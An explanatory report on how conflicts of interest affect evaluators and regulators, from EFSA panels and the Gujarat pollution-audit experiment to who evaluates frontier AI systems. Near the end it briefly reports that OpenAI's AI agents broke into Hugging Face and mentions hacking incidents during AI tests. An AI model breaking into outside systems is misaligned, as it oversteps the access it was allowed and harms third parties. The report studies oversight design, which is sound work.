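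Recusal suits a member with an isolated tie. It does not help when the tie affects most of the agenda, because the member would miss most discussions, or when so many members have ties that nobody competent would be left. In those cases a body has to exclude people from the start or accept the conflict. EFSA's central rule is that "current Industry Employment or current Industry Financial Investments are considered incompatible with membership". The table gives its main rules for scientific panels and working groups.

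| Interest | Current | Ended less than two years ago | Ended two to five years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in food or feed companies | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Job in the food or feed industry | Barred | Barred | Allowed, but not as chair |
| Private consultancy on the group's subject | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Private consultancy on another subject | Allowed, with recusal from overlapping items | Allowed | Allowed |
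| More than 25% private funding for research on the group's subject | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| 25% or less | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

EFSA's June 2024 independence policy calls industry jobs and investments "a red line". EFSA also excludes employees of non-governmental organisations (EFSA, 2024).

The limit on private research funding is a percentage, so an expert can receive a large sum without exceeding it. In EFSA's own example, an expert who gets €60,000 of €200,000 in relevant research funding from private sources (30%) has a conflict, but one who gets €2.4 million of €10 million (24%) does not.

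Critics have long wanted EFSA to adopt stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated in 2017 that 46 per cent of EFSA's experts had financial conflicts of interest. That figure uses a broader definition of a conflict than EFSA's and does not measure how many opinions were biased. In NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017), the group's researcher Martin Pigeon objected that EFSA compared an expert's interests only with the mandate of the particular panel. The current rules still do this for consultants. A scientist who advises a company on food additives could chair a panel on pesticides, even if the company sells both. EFSA would make her withdraw from any item that overlapped with her consultancy, but it would not exclude her from the panel for wanting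 to keep the client.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) named the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, as a better model. IARC convenes experts to decide whether a substance can cause cancer. If someone has essential knowledge but a disqualifying conflict, IARC can include them as an "invited specialist", who may contribute information but may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. EFSA has a similar category, hearing experts, who can present material and answer questions but can't draft, vote or join the discussion of the final opinion. These roles are a good answer to the argument that excluding people with conflicts wastes expertise, because a company's toxicologist can explain an experiment without deciding what it proves. They work less well when the panel needs the specialist's judgement about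 which evidence to trust.

Some bodies let conflicted experts in fully through waivers. American law allows a federal advisory committee, including the FDA's drug panels, to use a conflicted member if an official certifies that the need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". EFSA's test is narrower. It grants waivers only for working groups and for the meetings that review pesticide assessments, and only if all of the following apply:

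- the person's expertise is essential;
- a search has failed to find a suitable alternative;
- the person could not contribute adequately as a hearing expert.

EFSA can't grant a waiver to anyone who currently works in industry or invests in an affected company. An expert who receives a waiver can't chair the group or act as its rapporteur. The requirement to search for another expert before granting a waiver is valuable because officials who already want a particular expert can easily persuade themselves that the expert is indispensable.

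None of this evidence shows how much recusal or exclusion improves a panel's findings. The studies of FDA votes suggest that some conflicts matter, but also that excluding conflicted members can leave a panel with less expertise, so a government that excludes people has to consider who will replace them.

### The 2017 ban at the US Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a clear example of this problem. On 31 October 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over the previous three years. The ban did not apply to people who worked for state, tribal or local governments that received EPA money, and Pruitt did not introduce a similar ban on people who worked for the industries the EPA regulates.

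The argument for the policy was reasonable. A scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's grants may hesitate to tell the agency that its proposed rule rests on poor evidence. Under Thompson's definition, her grant is a secondary interest, as a company's grant would be. However, the EPA had long allowed grant-holders to advise it, and it normally had outside scientists review applications before it awarded grants. A grant-holder also doesn't automatically gain when the agency tightens a limit, whereas a manufacturer usually loses.

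Several academics lost their seats. Robyn Wilson, a risk researcher at Ohio State University, refused to resign or give up her grant, and the EPA removed her from its Science Advisory Board. Pruitt's new appointees included people from the oil company Phillips 66 and the American Chemistry Council, an industry association. The board's new chairman, Michael Honeycutt, was the chief toxicologist of the Texas environmental regulator and a critic of the EPA's air-pollution limits. Tony Cox, a consultant who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, became chairman of the committee that advises on air quality.

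The ban therefore removed people with ties to the regulator and made more room for people with ties to regulated companies. The new members were not necessarily worse scientists, and some of the changes would have happened anyway as terms expired. But the EPA is a major funder of research on pollution and health, so the best-known university researchers in that field are likely to hold its grants. Excluding them was bound to deprive the committees of some of their most relevant expertise.

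Wilson and other scientists sued, as did several organisations. In February 2020 a federal court in New York ruled against the EPA because it had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its earlier practice. In April the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal of the case Wilson had joined, and also found that the agency had failed to justify the change. The EPA announced in June that it would not appeal the New York ruling. The judges decided that an agency must explain why it changes its definition of a conflict, but not that government grants can never create one.

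### Balanced membership and cooling-off periods

A body that can't find enough experts without ties may try to balance its membership instead. Federal law requires the US National Academies to make their best efforts to keep each committee "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy to be appropriate" for its task. The same provision allows a member with a relevant conflict only if the Academies disclose the conflict promptly and publicly and decide that it is unavoidable.

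The weakness of the balance requirement is the phrase "as determined by the Academy". There is no agreed way to count viewpoints, so whoever appoints the committee has a lot of discretion. Pruitt also appealed to balance in 2017, when he asked for more members from state governments and different parts of the country. Balance is most useful when the main factions in a dispute are known and each can nominate someone competent. It can do little about an assumption the whole field shares. There is also no good measurement of whether balanced committees reach more accurate conclusions.

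Cooling-off periods cover ties that have recently ended. EFSA's restrictions on jobs, consultancies and private research funding "last for two years after the competing activity has ended". Two years is a compromise. Gratitude and friendships can last much longer, but excluding everyone who has ever worked in industry would remove a lot of practical knowledge. Shares have no cooling-off period, so an expert can sell them and join a panel the next day. This makes some sense because her wealth no longer depends on the company.

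EFSA is also more lenient towards experts who review pesticide assessments if they now work for a public institution. They can take part even if they recently left a private job or consultancy, unless their former employer or client submitted the dossier under review. This rule prevents the most obvious conflict but allows for the small number of pesticide specialists that national authorities can send.

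These rules cover past ties, so they do not address the hope of a future job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reformed American company auditing, partly addresses it. Under the Act, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or certain other senior officers worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. An auditor who wants such a job has to wait, or the company has to find another accounting firm. This discourages a quick move, but an auditor can still be lenient today in the hope of an offer in two years.

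### A ban on selling other services

The accounting scandals that led to Sarbanes-Oxley had also drawn attention to the other services auditors sold. Arthur Andersen audited Enron and failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. By then, according to Cain's dissertation, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing.

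A company can discreetly reward or punish its auditor through consulting contracts, because cancelling one doesn't attract the attention that dismissing the auditor would. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an auditor from selling a client, "contemporaneously with the audit, any non-audit service" on a list that includes bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems, and legal work. Auditors can still sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

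The law also set up a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors' work. Every year it must inspect firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it must inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine selected audits and can find that the auditors did not gather enough evidence for their opinion. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that the board can also investigate auditors, fine them and decide who may perform audits.

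Because Congress introduced these changes together, the effect of the ban on other services is hard to isolate. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in Gujarat on this safeguard, which Congress had not tested. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

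The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who cheated. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently had not taken all the readings they reported.

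For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a new system with four changes.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-inspection | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
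| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the repeats |

Each change removed a different reason to cheat. Random assignment meant that a plant could not choose a lenient auditor, so an auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. The fixed fee covered the cost of the work and did not depend on the result. Repeat measurements created a risk that a false report would be caught, and auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

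The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system near the end of the second year, to measure cheating. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Of their readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

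Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 16 to 31 points), or about 80 per cent. Soot and dust readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The same firm behaved differently depending on who chose it, who paid it and who might check its work, so the higher figures were not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

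About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (interval about 0.02 to 0.40). This result is less certain than the fall in false reports, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

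The dirtiest plants were the ones that cut their pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator disconnected plants from water or electricity, or threatened to close them, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits might have produced more accurate reports without reducing pollution.

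Duflo and colleagues could not work out how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fees and continue to invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for ones willing to risk being caught by the checks. Randomly assigned auditors paid the old price would be unable to afford the measurements.

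Two findings hint at the safeguards' separate effects. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system compared with the old. That suggests the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues didn't assign its timing at random, so another change at that time could explain the rise. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at a plant under the old system also began to report more accurately at other such plants, apparently because they realised they could be checked again.

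The result applies most strongly to evaluators who check products against a standard, such as TÜV Rheinland, and less strongly to those who decide what counts as a hazard. Pollution auditors can be rewarded for accuracy because a second team can repeat a reading a few days later and expect a similar answer, but nobody can check a panel's opinion on whether a chemical might cause cancer in thirty years this way. Research funds paid for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a permanent levy or try to influence whoever controlled the money. It was also too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude.

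Even so, the reform looked affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its cost at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, against $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. In every other audit market they knew of, the company under audit hired the auditor directly.

### The Health Effects Institute

A body can also take industry money for decades without losing its credibility. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, funds and reviews research on the health effects of air pollution, especially from vehicles. It typically receives half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines in the United States. There were 28 such companies in 2000. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* records a grant of $25 million over five years.

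The institute's hardest test involved the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that adults in the most polluted city had a 26 per cent higher death rate than those in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied heavily on this result when it proposed fine-particle limits that would be expensive for industry.

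Opponents demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused to publish it because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes how Douglas Dockery, who led the study, arrived in Washington in 1997 to find protesters in white lab coats with signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" The protesters worked for an industry-backed group, Citizens for a Sound Economy.

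The Health Effects Institute could give an independent team access to the data without making the participants' records public. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician, to examine the Six Cities study and a larger study that used American Cancer Society data. The institute had the team first check a sample of the original records and repeat the calculations, then try other statistical models to see whether the results held.

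The team found the records in good order, with two errors in 250 dates of death, two in 250 causes of death, and somewhat more in participants' answers about dust and fumes at work. Its recalculated increase in the death rate was 28 per cent, close to Harvard's 26. The other models generally supported the link between fine particles and deaths, but also showed that the link was stronger among people with less education and that sulphur dioxide might play a part. These complications made the report more convincing, because a team that only wanted to vindicate Harvard could have avoided looking for them.

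The institute published *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* in July 2000, and it largely settled whether the original researchers had handled their data honestly. A Fox News commentator complained that the report had appeared three years after the EPA finalised its rules and had reached its results with essentially the same methods. The first part of the reanalysis did use the same methods, by design, but the second part used alternative models. Some politicians still wanted the raw data, and a House committee subpoenaed it in 2013.

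Several features of the institute help to explain why industry funding did not discredit the result.

- The two sources of money had opposite interests. Carmakers would have welcomed evidence against the Six Cities study, and the EPA needed it to stand. A bias towards either funder would have given the other a strong reason to object.
- Neither funder controlled the work. The Health Effects Institute describes "complete autonomy" in setting its research priorities and reaching its conclusions, under an independent board.
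- Different people commissioned the research and judged it. The institute has one committee to oversee studies and another to review their results, so the scientists who chose a project don't also decide whether it succeeded.
- Krewski's team had the original data. It did not have to take Harvard's word for anything, whereas an ordinary reviewer would have seen only the published paper.

The result also went against the interests of the carmakers that supplied half the budget. That is better evidence of independence than any declaration, although an evaluator can't plan for such a result. If the reanalysis had found serious mistakes, the structure would have been just as sound, but environmental groups would probably have pointed to the carmakers' money.

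The Health Effects Institute's success can't by itself show which feature of its design mattered most. Tobacco companies also paid for research through organisations with scientific boards, and few people trusted the results once the companies' documents became public. Those organisations did not have a government agency supplying half the money and watching for bias in the companies' favour. The Institute's arrangement depends on both funders, because without the EPA's share, vehicle makers alone would be funding its research on vehicle pollution.

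## Are several evaluators more credible than one?

The Health Effects Institute got its money from two funders who wanted opposite results. A government that can't balance funders this way within one body could appoint several bodies and compare their reports. How much that helps depends largely on whether the same pressure acts on all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 products of some kind carry a serious hazard, so an untested one has a 20 per cent chance of being hazardous. A test detects 90 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe products. An evaluator with no conflict of interest reports whatever the test shows. The conflicted evaluator in this example replaces half of its adverse findings with clean reports. Many evaluators with a conflict of interest would never do this, but outsiders can't tell which ones would.

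If unconflicted evaluators tested all 10,000 products, they would miss 200 hazards and correctly clear 7,200 safe products, so 200 of their 7,400 clean reports (2.7 per cent) would be wrong. Conflicted evaluators would also miss 200 hazards, and they would suppress 900 of the 1,800 they detected, so they would clear 1,100 hazardous products. They would also suppress 400 of their 800 false alarms, which would raise the number of safe products they cleared to 7,600. As a result, 1,100 of their 8,700 clean reports (12.6 per cent) would be wrong.

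The table extends the sum to pairs of evaluators who both issue clean reports.

| Who reports that the product is clean | Hazardous products cleared | Safe products cleared | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unconflicted evaluator | 200 | 7,200 | 2.7% |
| One conflicted evaluator | 1,100 | 7,600 | 12.6% |
| Two conflicted evaluators who suppress independently | 605 | 7,220 | 7.7% |
| Two conflicted evaluators under the same pressure | 1,010 | 7,240 | 12.2% |
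| One conflicted and one unconflicted evaluator | 110 | 6,840 | 1.6% |

"The same pressure" means both evaluators suppress their findings on the same occasions, perhaps because a developer has threatened to cut off anyone who criticises a particular product. The second evaluator then adds almost no information. Ten clean reports under the same pressure would leave the probability of a hazard at 15.6 per cent. Ten honest tests of a safe product would usually produce at least one false alarm, so ten clean reports are a sign of suppression.

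An adverse report deserves the same trust whether or not the evaluators who issue it have conflicts of interest. Unconflicted evaluators would report 1,800 real hazards and 800 false alarms, and conflicted ones would report 900 real hazards and 400 false alarms, so a reported hazard is 69 per cent likely to be real in both cases.

These results assume that each evaluator runs its own test and that the tests go wrong independently. Two evaluators that rely on the same data from a developer can make the same mistake, even without any pressure. The results also assume that conflicted evaluators suppress real and false alarms equally often and never invent one, and that the reader knows how often they suppress findings, which in practice nobody does.

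The second evaluator doesn't have to be impartial, as long as its bias runs opposite to the first's. Suppose a hostile critic reports half of its clean results as alarms. A clean report from this critic still lowers the probability of a hazard from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent, while an alarm raises it to only 30 per cent.

### Glyphosate

In practice, evaluators rarely run separate tests, and when they disagree it can be hard to find out why. Glyphosate, the active substance in Roundup and many other weedkillers, is an example. In March 2015 the cancer agency IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard, and the European Chemicals Agency and the US EPA also decided not to call it a carcinogen.

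EFSA's conclusion about glyphosate was about hazard, as IARC's was, although their disagreement is often attributed to their different mandates. IARC broadly identifies hazards, while regulators estimate risk at the doses people meet in practice. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports that an expert workshop did not count this difference among the main causes. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, which explains the European assessment, does list the two bodies' aims as a factor, along with their evidence and methods.

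Another difference is that IARC considered studies of finished weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while EFSA's verdict applied to the pure substance. Finished products contain other chemicals, and *Glyphosate Use, Toxicity and Occurrence in Food* describes a study that found damage to human liver, lung and nerve cells, possibly caused by those chemicals. The distinction matters to anyone spraying a field, but the workshop didn't regard it as a main cause of the split either.

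Both bodies used the same published studies of people. IARC concluded that these studies provided "limited" evidence of cancer, while the EU assessors thought the results were too contradictory to support even that conclusion. The two bodies had different animal evidence. IARC works from public documents, so it relied on official summaries of the manufacturers' experiments. The EU assessors had the full reports and a larger set of data on rats and mice, and they considered most of these results negative and the positive ones inconsistent.

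The workshop traced much of the disagreement to the statistics. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups in an experiment, while a pairwise test compares one dosed group with undosed animals. EFSA and the EPA discounted some significant trends partly because the pairwise tests were not significant. Yet under the EPA's own guidelines, a significant result from either test is enough to rule out chance. Requiring both makes it easier to miss a real effect, but accepting either produces more false alarms, especially when researchers examine many kinds of tumour. The regulators therefore had a reason for caution, even if their guidelines didn't support it.

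None of this requires bad faith, but both sides faced accusations. Critics of IARC pointed to Christopher Portier, an American scientist who advised its panel and later worked as a paid consultant for lawyers suing Monsanto, the maker of Roundup. He attended as an invited specialist, which excluded him from the evaluation itself. Critics of the European verdict complained that the manufacturers had supplied most of the animal studies, and that the German institute that drafted the assessment had copied passages from the companies' application. The institute replied that it had checked the material before using it.

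The charge against the European side is more serious because it concerns the evidence and text of the assessment, whereas Portier had no vote. But neither charge shows which statistical test was right, and a statistician can examine that question without knowing who paid whom.

The three regulators' agreement against IARC, the cancer agency, is also much weaker evidence than three separate tests would be, because they relied on many of the same company studies and at least two of them discounted the trends for the same reason. IARC followed different rules of evidence and did not license products. Its dissent drew attention to a choice of method that few people would have noticed if all four had agreed.

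### When the developer can shop around

Several evaluators can be less credible than one if the developer decides which report the public sees. Suppose the unconflicted evaluators in the example work for a developer that can quietly hire another after each adverse report, up to a total of five, and publish the first clean one. About 41 per cent of hazardous products would get a clean report, compared with 10 per cent if the developer had only one attempt. A product with a published clean report would then have a 9.3 per cent chance of being hazardous instead of 2.7 per cent, even though every evaluator was honest. A government could prevent this by requiring developers to register each evaluation before it starts, as leading medical journals require for drug trials, and also to publish every result.

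Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares this with the credit ratings that issuers of mortgage securities paid for before 2008, when any penalty for an overly generous rating was years away and too small to threaten the rating agency.

Scholl adds that customers may not object. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because her own building would burn. But a company that buys an AI system may prefer one that has met only the minimum requirements, since much of the harm from an accident could fall on other people.

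### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that governments can make competition between evaluators work in the public's favour. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a market in private regulators, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed the idea. Her co-author Jack Clark worked for OpenAI at the time of the first paper and has since moved to Anthropic, another leading developer, so he has a strong commercial tie.

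The proposed system has four steps:

- The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
- It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
- Every developer has to hire one of them and can switch to another.
- The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. Under their system, elected governments would choose the goals, and private regulators would have a financial reason to invent better ways of meeting them. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy different national requirements without dealing with a separate body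 in each.

The proposal depends on the claim that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because every licence would require the same outcome. This is plausible for self-driving cars, since crashes are common enough to count, but much less plausible for rare catastrophes. In the proposal's example of AI systems that might help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator would have to provide "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to such misuse, and an expert group would decide what that means. Nobody can count the attacks that a good test prevented, so the government would still depend on a single expert panel above the regulators, and would need to ask the same questions about its members' commercial ties.

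Hadfield and Clark acknowledge many of the dangers. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little work to sustain competing regulators. Regulators might also collude with each other or help their clients cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, also notes that AI companies might buy the start-ups meant to regulate them.

Proponents of competing private regulators treat the rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as failures of government oversight, which they think would be easier in their system. Officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. This reply is fair for a large industry, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI systems, so adding private regulators would hardly reduce the number of organisations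 to supervise. Rival regulators could also expose only the cheating they were able to detect.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Supporters of licensing have answered by comparing it with the current system. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public learned of several hacking incidents during AI tests only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, and Hadfield advises it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also argues for a recent bill in Congress, under which the government would decide what level of risk is acceptable.

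Both replies support outside evaluators and public standards, but neither explains why the developer should choose the evaluator. The Institute criticises this arrangement, and the Gujarat experiment removed it.

### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer takes the developer's money too, but it has to pay if the developer causes harm that the policy covers. It therefore loses money if it is too lenient, whereas a certifier may lose only some of its reputation.

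There are old precedents for insurers assessing safety. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, the model for Germany's technical inspection bodies. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives an example from nuclear power. In the 1970s, American insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance but finished his research before joining it.

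Insurers can refuse cover, inspect their customers and charge more for dangerous behaviour. Even crude premiums that rise with a developer's size would make the developer pay now for some of the harm it might do later. Trout concedes that insurance can encourage recklessness, because the policyholder no longer bears the full loss. He thinks insurance does more good than harm where companies already have too little reason to be careful, as he believes AI developers do.

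However, insurers care about claims, which depend on the law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their actions unless they are legally liable for them. Some insurers have found it cheaper to avoid liability than to prevent harm. Trout describes cases after cyberattacks in which lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The insurer suppressed an adverse finding because it had a large financial stake in the outcome. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence.

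The insurance available is also tiny compared with the possible damage. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, so an insurer with that limit would have covered at most 0.5 per cent of a similar loss. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

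Large developers that can't get outside insurance may insure themselves through a subsidiary, which would provide little independent scrutiny. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. No single developer could control its board, and each would have a reason to restrain the others because one disaster could turn the public against them all. But the owners would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient standards, as in the "same pressure" case in the worked example. Trout suggests that if a mutual fails, the government could compel insurers to provide cover through a joint company.

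Insurers would still need to know what they were insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that independent verification has to come first, because without it insurers have no trusted basis for judging catastrophic risk. Trout is more optimistic because testing a live AI system for weaknesses is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant, but someone still has to do the testing. Insurance is therefore more useful for changing who hires the evaluator than for replacing the evaluator. An evaluator hired by the insurer has less reason to please the developer, provided the insurer has enough money at stake to want the truth.

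### Between one body and a market

A government can also keep a single official verdict and pay other teams to challenge it. The challengers would need the same data as the official body, and funding that neither that body nor the developers control. The reanalysis of the Six Cities study worked much like this. Challengers can be openly hostile to the developer, because a hostile team's failure to find a hazard is strong evidence of safety. Warnings from a hostile team are less reliable, so the team should publish enough evidence for others to check them.

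Another option is to license several bodies and assign them to developers at random, which prevents developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. A government could restore some of that competition by giving more assignments to bodies whose results hold up when someone repeats their tests. This would reward accuracy instead of leniency, but only where repeat tests are possible.

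The cheapest option is to keep one body and make it publish dissents. Members who disagreed with a finding would explain why under their own names, and the report would record any serious dispute with the developer. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent security reviewer decide which dangerous details to withhold, while the public record still shows the evaluator's conclusion and that there was a disagreement. Dissents don't add new tests, and they are unlikely if the sitting members choose only like-minded colleagues.

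The next table applies the worked example to the three designs.

| Design | Assumption | Chance of a hazard after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One conflicted body | It suppresses half of its adverse findings | 12.6% |
| The same body with a hostile challenger | The challenger turns half of its own clean results into alarms, but both report that the product is clean | 1.6% |
| Bodies assigned by lot, with fixed fees and repeat checks | Suppression falls by 80%, like false reports in Gujarat | 5.0% |
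| One body that must publish dissents | Dissenters reveal half of the suppressed findings | 8.1% |

All the assumptions except the Gujarat figure are invented, and the challenger has an advantage because it runs a second test. Even so, dissents do nearly as well here as a second conflicted body that suppresses findings independently of the first, and they cost far less.

The best design depends on the evaluator's job. Assigning evaluators by lot suits product testing, where there are many similar jobs and a second team can repeat a measurement. Funded challengers are better for disputed hazards such as glyphosate, because they can question the choice of studies and statistical tests. In a field with too few specialists for a second team, published dissents may be the only feasible option, and their value depends on who appoints the members.

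## Who evaluates frontier AI systems now, and what ties do they have?

Developers still do most evaluations of frontier AI systems themselves and report them in system cards, the documents that describe how a model was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

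The same outside evaluators appeared on the cards of several developers, and some had received money from developers they helped evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders appeared repeatedly. Funding was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

Chance is a weak baseline because funders specialise and follow one another, so funding in almost any small field would be more concentrated than if it were allocated at random. The result shows that outside evaluators share funders, but not that the funders influence them. A simple count also gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of expert work. The study covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclosed, so it misses tests left out of system cards and unannounced grants.

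*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, and the US testing centre CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as examples of government ones. These evaluators have mostly tested what models can do, and only a few developers have taken part, all voluntarily. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have lacked access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can find out whether it will help someone write malicious software, but not whether the company would notice a model misbehaving during training.

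This became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

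On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By late November the two companies had announced a total of six arrangements, and their terms were very different.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Faculty would also "red-team" models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The evaluators would be able to observe models during training and speak directly to Anthropic's employees. Each company expected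 to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" instead in the long term. Neither source existed in September, so a developer that wanted evaluators quickly had to pay them or find some with their own funding.

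Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a stronger tie than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its AI model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In March 2026, Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture had projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year.

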